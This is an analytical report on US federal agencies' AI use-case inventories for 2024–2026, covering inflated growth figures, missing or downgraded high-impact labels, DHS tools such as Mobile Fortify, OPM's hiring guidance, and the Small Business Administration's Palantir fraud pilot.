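The 105% figure comes from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, which compared 3,611 use cases for 2025 with 1,757 for 2024. The 2024 figure is roughly the size of the first list for that year, which OMB released in December 2024 after several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline. Later additions raised the 2024 total to 2,133. OMB compiled the 2025 list more than two months after the publication deadline, which gave late agencies time to post, so 2,133 is the fairer baseline and gives growth of 69%.

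NASA listed 18 use cases for 2024 and 425 for 2025. Its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, said there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had previously left out, which complicates the comparison between the two years.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
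|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 release | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Corrected 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Corrected, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Corrected, without NASA or Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase over the corrected total. (Government Executive credited the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS, with driving the growth, but HHS added 176 entries and NASA added 407.)

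The last row leaves out Energy because the department has a similar history. Its total rose in 2023, fell in 2024, and grew by 330% to 340 in 2025. In GAO's July 2025 study of generative AI, officials at Energy and NASA attributed their 2024 declines to a clarified definition of research and development. Both agencies' 2025 growth therefore started from an unusually low base. Leaving out Energy is a strict test because it also removes any real growth the department had.

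Some everyday tools that agencies listed individually in 2024, however, have probably moved into the consolidated report, which would lower the 2025 count. The move was uneven, and Government Executive still found 102 individual entries that used a version of Microsoft's Copilot. When FedScoop asked whether the rise reflected better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the lists for Brookings, said that both had probably contributed, as had NASA.

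The evidence of real growth is stronger for the previous year. GAO found that the combined total for 11 agencies rose from 571 use cases in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, even though NASA's and Energy's totals fell. Generative AI use cases rose from 32 to 282, and GAO confirmed with the agencies which entries were generative AI. More than half of the 282 were still ideas, purchases in progress or tools in development.

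Published counts of agencies differ as well. Government Executive reported 56 submitting agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) and *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, from the data site AI Analytics, both counted 41 for the same 3,611 entries. The other 15 most likely sent OMB something other than a public individual entry, such as a consolidated report or a notice that they use no AI. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* compared the 56 with 41 agencies for 2024, an apparent increase of 15. If the counts of 41 are right for both years, the number did not change, and at least nine agencies must have dropped off, because Brookings found that nine reported for the first time in 2025.

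### Who has the AI, and how much of it is running

HHS listed the most use cases, 447, followed by NASA with 425, Veterans Affairs (VA) with 367, Energy with 340 and Justice with 314. These five agencies listed 52% of the total. At Justice, 170 entries support law enforcement, and at VA, 166 support health care.

Brookings found that agencies with more than 15,000 employees increased their share of reported use cases from 69% to 76% in a year. They averaged 211 use cases each, against 48 for midsize agencies and five for those with under 1,000 employees. Brookings suggests that differences in mission and in resources for experimenting partly explain this gap. NASA's new reporting may account for part of the large agencies' increase. If Brookings classed NASA as large, the share without it rose only to about 73%.

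Brookings found that nearly 60% of the use cases with a reported stage were in pilot or pre-deployment, and FedScoop reported that roughly 9% of all listed use cases had been retired. That leaves about three in ten, or perhaps 1,100, in full use. ExecutiveGov's higher count of more than 1,800 "deployed or piloted" use cases is compatible with this estimate because it includes pilots.

### What the entries can and cannot show

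Agencies report their own use cases and disagree about what counts as one. Federal employees told Brookings that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R or Stata as AI, occasionally several times, while others did not. Some listed the same tool repeatedly for different offices and gave it different risk labels. An agency can therefore have a long inventory because it uses a lot of AI or because it counts use cases liberally.

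Following a system from year to year is also hard. The inventories have a field for a use-case identifier, but OMB lets agencies delete it from the public version. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and found matches for more than 1,000 of the 2,133 use cases from 2024. Many of the rest may have ended or been renamed. The FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-recognition service, appeared in the Justice Department's 2023 inventory but not in the next one.

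In most entries, agencies did not say whether they built the AI or bought it. Among the roughly 1,600 entries with this information, contractors were involved in about 63%, and in 72% of those in full deployment. If these entries are typical, the contract terms in M-25-22 matter for most of the AI that agencies rely on, but too many entries are blank to be sure. Agencies also left the topic category empty for a significant portion of use cases. Science was the most common topic, which FedScoop traced to NASA.

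The inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting initiative, as well as AI used by the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, which are exempt, according to Brookings. The DOGE omission is a serious gap because the initiative set out to use technology against waste and fraud across federal programs, and outsiders would most want to examine those decisions.

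The inventories still contain information that would otherwise be hard to find. For example, the Administration for Children and Families, part of HHS, disclosed two tools that search for position descriptions and grants that conflict with Trump's orders against diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop she was "a little disappointed" in the 2025 release. VA's 2024 inventory had explained how the department managed risks and protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but much of that detail is missing from the 2025 version. Friedler acknowledged that VA might be taking the same care without publishing it, but the omission made her less confident.

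OMB argues that the slimmer format lets agencies concentrate on uses specific to their missions while still showing how widely AI has spread. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of CFO Act agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. This is hard to take literally, because at least six of the 24 agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employ fewer than 10,000 people, and the Agency for International Development has largely closed, so no more than 17 could qualify. Perhaps Ueland was counting contractors or licenses.

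Ueland is probably right about the direction, and license counts like Energy's are more informative about chatbots than dozens of near-identical entries. But Friedler's complaint is about systems that affect patients, which has little to do with access to a chatbot. OMB could have put everyday tools in a consolidated report and kept the detailed questions about risky ones.

Poor data is an old problem in these inventories. In its 2023 audit, GAO examined about 1,200 use cases that 20 large agencies had reported for fiscal year 2022, and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of them. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 correct their inventories. It still lists those 15 recommendations as open, and only four of the audit's 35 as closed. However, GAO's latest notes on them date from 2024, before OMB published the inventories for that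 year, so the open status is not evidence about the 2025 lists. For its July 2025 study, GAO judged the 2023 and 2024 data reliable enough for "a general overview" of the number and type of use cases. The 2025 data are probably about as reliable.

### The Small Business Administration's missing inventories

SBA had never published an inventory before March 2026, according to GAO's May 2026 audit, *AI in Small Business Contracting*. Officials gave GAO a different explanation for each period.

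SBA adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans. From 2021 to 2023, however, officials believed the agency had no AI to report because they had asked only within the chief information officer's office.

In 2024, SBA introduced an agency-wide form and compiled an internal list of 21 use cases. It promised on its website to publish the list by December but never did. Nobody could tell GAO why, or whether OMB had received the list. The responsible staff had left without documenting their decisions.

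In March 2025, SBA paused all its AI to review it against Trump's executive orders and the new leadership's priorities. The inventory it published a year later listed seven use cases, all with operational dates in 2025. But officials told GAO that these were at an early stage and had no end users, and that the pause was still in force. OMB's form also uses the operational date field for a pilot's start date, which may explain the discrepancy, but a reader could easily mistake a trial for a working system.

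GAO recommended that SBA write procedures for reporting its AI and assign staff to do it. SBA agreed, and GAO initially listed the recommendation as open. FedScoop reported that the House Small Business Committee then unanimously approved a bill that would require a yearly report to Congress on SBA's use of AI.

In September 2026, SBA's inspector general found that the new inventory was also incomplete, omitting a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA managers disputed that the pilot was high-impact, but the inventory should include lower-risk pilots too. The inspector general recommended a process for collecting use cases from every part of the agency, much as GAO had in May. SBA agreed again, and its deputy chief information officer, Douglas Robertson, said the agency was "actively working" on its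 governance and risk management.

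## The April 2026 deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI and the disputes after it

According to Brookings, agencies labeled 445 of their 3,611 use cases for 2025 (12.3%) as high-impact. In 2024 they labeled 351 as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, or 16.5% of a shorter list. The share fell partly because of NASA's newly listed research, since only one of NASA's uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share is nearly 14%.

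Three departments account for most of the 445 high-impact uses. Such uses make up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs (VA), 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security (DHS), according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. That is about 215 uses at VA, 113 at Justice and 55 at DHS. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which has the longest inventory, labeled two uses high-impact. Commerce left the category out of its inventory.

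FedScoop found another 110 cases in OMB's combined list in which agencies accepted that M-25-21 presumes a use to be high-impact but decided that the use did not meet the definition.

### Which uses lost the label

Brookings could trace 207 of the 351 uses that agencies had flagged in 2024. Of these, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice, such as machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats. Eight other uses gained a label, including some for health care billing and diagnosis. Brookings could not match the other 144 flagged uses, so the apparent continuity may not extend to them. Nobody outside the agencies knows how many of those ended and how many continued under a new name without the label.

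None of the four HHS uses flagged in 2024 kept its label. One is a Palantir system that extracts details about parents from border officials' notices on children separated from their families. HHS argued that the tool only extracts data points and that no significant decision is based on them. Another 2024 entry described AI that would sort reports about the safety of children released from federal care and recommend which to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry does not mention prioritization. The lower label is reasonable if HHS dropped that function, but the inventory does not show whether HHS changed the tool or only its description.

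HHS did not list a planned scholarship tool as even presumed high-impact, which is harder to defend. The tool would "do the first cut at scoring" applicants' essays for health service scholarships. That score would affect who gets money for education, which is much closer to the definition of high-impact AI than extracting names from a form.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

Brookings reported on 15 April 2026 that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. Its data almost certainly predate the updates that agencies made around the 3 April deadline. At about that time, VA alone filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, equal to a fifth of all 445 high-impact uses, deployed or not. If Brookings had counted those 90 as complete, the incomplete share could not have exceeded 80%. The 85% figure is therefore a baseline for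 judging the deadline's effect.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the inventories.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What it did in its updated inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All safeguards are in place; it paused or stopped any use that fell short | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
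| VA | It complied | Filled in the fields for 90 deployed uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use has proper guardrails | Marked monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | It decommissioned nothing | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | Downgraded a records tool; left its one deployed high-impact use short of the requirements |
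| Energy | No reply | Downgraded its two deployed high-impact uses |
| General Services Administration | It had not needed to terminate anything | Gave no risk levels |

VA did the most, and its list includes tools that help clinicians review colonoscopies and breast exams. However, the department supplied the answers itself, and no outside auditor has checked them. An empty field in another agency's list is weak evidence that the agency lacks the safeguards, because M-25-21 requires agencies to document them and be ready to report them to OMB, which an agency could do without updating its public list. EPA's position is clearer because it kept a high-impact tool in use after the deadline while listing requirements it had not met, and M-25-21 allows that only with a waiver.

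The two uses that the Department of Energy downgraded were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The original label may have been a mistake, because a general office assistant is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, though the timing of the change looks convenient for the department.

FedScoop described only one waiver in use, also at Energy. It exempts from independent review a Los Alamos tool that finds lessons learned in old documents. Energy classed the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Another oddity is that both laboratories are government-owned and contractor-run, and the legal definition of "agency" that M-25-21 adopts excludes such facilities, though the memo does cover AI used on an agency's behalf. Most agencies' inventories did not mention waivers. Vought requires an agency with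 no active waivers or determinations to say so publicly, so omitting them from the inventory doesn't satisfy the rule unless the agency has posted a statement elsewhere.

Transportation, Commerce, HHS, Justice and DHS had posted no update when FedScoop reported in April. Justice and DHS together hold more than a third of the government's high-impact uses, so this is the largest gap in the public evidence on the deadline. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings did not accept that as an excuse because agencies had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

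### Mobile Fortify and Homeland Security's late update

The most controversial tool on DHS's list is Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and check their identity against government biometric records. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it in May 2025, according to FedScoop. ICE's entry, as copied on the third-party site DHS AI Explorer, listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, independent review and the fail-safe as still in progress in January 2026. ICE also wrote that it had not trained, tested or evaluated the underlying models, which it uses through CBP.

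ICE's testing of the app was still unfinished eight months after launch, so it no longer counted as pre-deployment testing. But ICE had not yet violated M-25-21. It launched the app on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after Vought's memo replaced the Biden-era safeguards and more than ten months before the new ones were due. During that year, agencies could deploy high-impact tools with no federal deadline for safeguards in force.

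By its July 2026 inventory update, DHS had filled in most of the safeguard information for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. The article did not report what DHS had entered for Mobile Fortify. Anex-Ries asked what had been happening between April and July with the tools that previously had no such information. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

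*Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a DHS document that sets out plans to issue immigration agents' facial recognition technology to local police. M-25-21 governs only federal agencies' own use of AI, so it may not cover a local officer who runs a search for a local case, even if the software is the same.

Several July changes reduced what the public can see:

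- CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, and deleted the safeguard information it had already supplied. It gave no justification in the inventory, although M-25-21 requires agencies to publish one. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, called this perhaps "the most troubling entry in the set".
- ICE moved a license-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress". ICE did not explain how a tool already in operation met the memo's conditions for exempting pilots.
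- The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) removed its entry for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer travelers' questions, without giving a reason.

Other changes were improvements. TSA reclassified its Answer Engine screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards. However, it marked the appeal process as not applicable, and Bowman objected that the tool could prevent someone from traveling. ICE disclosed the vendor, risks and mitigation for a translation tool used in immigration interviews. It also disclosed that the tool had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory still listed it as pre-deployment.

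ICE retired two high-impact tools. Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, rated how likely people were to abscond while awaiting immigration proceedings outside detention, on a scale of one to five. The other tool screened résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using high-impact tools that cannot meet the safeguards, so the deadline may have prompted ICE to retire them. But FedScoop reported no official reason, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended.

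### When human review takes a tool out of the category

DHS also downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers search with facial recognition to detect visa fraud. DHS said the output is not a principal basis for any decision. Agencies gave the same reason for more than half of the 32 downgrades that Brookings found. M-25-21 allows that reason, but under the memo a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

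The most detailed attempt to reconcile those two rules is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM asks what "in fact supplies the justification" for a decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI-assisted work, OPM considers that the official's own judgment supplies the justification, and the tool is generally not high-impact.

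OPM accepts that résumé screening is presumed high-impact. In one possible use, software finds and summarizes the parts of an application that bear on the minimum qualifications, with references to the original documents. An official then reads the whole application, compares it with the requirements and records a decision based on the documents. OPM would usually treat this use as outside the high-impact category if the official would have reached the same result from the documents alone. The agency also has to check the tool's accuracy by sampling, especially where its output could eliminate an applicant.

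OPM applies the same reasoning to tools that recommend rejecting applicants or rank them by score. But if officials in practice approve the output without looking at the record, the use is high-impact despite the formal review. The use is also high-impact if the written reasons for a rejection merely restate the AI's, and probably if nobody can trace a score back to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. The agency must document each finding that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. OPM supplied model wording for these findings and separate wording for waiver requests.

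OPM developed the memo in consultation with OMB but states that its assessments "are not official OMB determinations". If the memo conflicts with M-25-21, M-25-21 prevails.

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, defended the approach in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. He argued that agencies had been "overly cautious" and had often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. HR employees who try a new tool risk being accused of misuse, while others get the benefits, so many of them do nothing. The resulting delay hurts applicants and short-staffed offices. The government takes 87 days on average to hire someone, against a target of 80.

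Critics object mainly to the "principal basis" test, which Wirtschafter called an "extremely narrow" definition. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden-era policies, thought the test confused some officials and gave others a loophole. High-impact systems often combine software with a human process, and it can be very hard to tell whether the software is a principal basis for the decision. She suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which would be easier to answer.

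In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed OPM's clear instructions but worried about tools that strongly influence an outcome and still escape the safeguards. He considered applicant evaluation the most striking example, since summaries and recommendations are likely to greatly affect who gets a job. He and OPM agree that agencies may still use a tool labeled high-impact, which weakens the case for avoiding the label to speed up adoption.

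Friedler's line would be clearer, but it would also cover trivial tools, such as one that sorts applications by date using a learned model. OPM's functional question is better than asking whether a human signed the form, but under it, the justification must come from either the official or the AI. A decision can have more than one principal basis, and an official who weighs a score alongside the file may be relying on both. The memo's description of AI risk also includes cases where AI "merely informs" a decision, though that passage does not define high-impact AI.

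Starr's evidence of excessive caution comes from conversations with agencies about hiring. The inventories suggest the opposite for AI in general, with four times as many downgrades as upgrades among the uses Brookings matched. Both could be true, because an agency too nervous to adopt a hiring tool would have none to list in its inventory.

Even if OPM is right about the definition, only an official who reads every application in full clearly qualifies for its exemption, and doing so saves less time than relying on summaries. Agencies that adopt AI because they are short of staff therefore have a strong incentive to let the review become a formality.

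Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, has already questioned whether agencies have the resources for such review. He said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would let AI agents work unattended only with minimal privileges, a good risk management framework and well-protected, continuously monitored networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of CBP argued for keeping humans involved. Rojas was speaking about IT, and his remarks are not department policy. But if similar shortages affect the offices that decide on jobs or benefits, the independent review that OPM's exemption depends on will be hard to provide.

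### The Small Business Administration's fraud pilot

In January 2026, the Small Business Administration (SBA) signed a $300,000 contract with the data-analysis company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA then reported no high-impact AI uses. Its managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed in an advisory published in September, FedScoop reported.

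The inspector general has the stronger argument on procedure. Fraud detection is on the memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, so on the stricter reading SBA had to document why the pilot was an exception and publish a summary. SBA's report that it had no high-impact uses is weak evidence because it had not implemented any process for identifying them.

SBA (2026) announced in July that Palantir's software would flag anomalies, look for signs of coordinated schemes, speed up investigative leads and identify money for further action. On substance, the managers have a reasonable argument only if investigators build each flagged case from the original file, as with the benefits agency in the earlier example. OPM's reasoning about hiring would then support them by analogy.

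By then, SBA had announced the suspension of more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers in five states, 112,000 of them in California, over more than $10 billion in suspected fraud. A suspended borrower cannot get future small business or disaster loans or take part in SBA's contracting program for disadvantaged firms. SBA did not say how many of these borrowers, if any, Palantir's software had identified. But if the software produced future lists of that length, staff could hardly give every case the full independent review that OPM describes, and the managers' position would be difficult to maintain.

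SBA might instead rely on the exemption for pilots, which doesn't depend on the tool's classification. Relying on it became harder in July, when the agency described its expanded work with Palantir as a "new phase" that formalized the pilot. A program that covers pandemic fraud nationwide is also not obviously limited in scale or duration.

SBA had not convened a governance board, which could have examined the question before the inspector general did. It also had no generative AI policy and, almost a year after the deadline, no final AI strategy. Managers said they had spent the past year improving IT infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability, which would prepare the agency for more advanced tools. The inspector general replied that those investments were more likely to succeed with proper AI governance.

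Besides the better inventory process, the inspector general recommended that SBA:

- finish the board's charter and convene it;
- complete and publish the AI strategy and compliance plan;
- set up a process for reviewing and updating its IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity policies;
- adopt a generative AI policy with safeguards;
- develop a better way of identifying high-impact uses.

SBA agreed to all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close each one when the agency provides evidence that it has acted. As FedScoop describes them, none requires SBA to reclassify the Palantir pilot.
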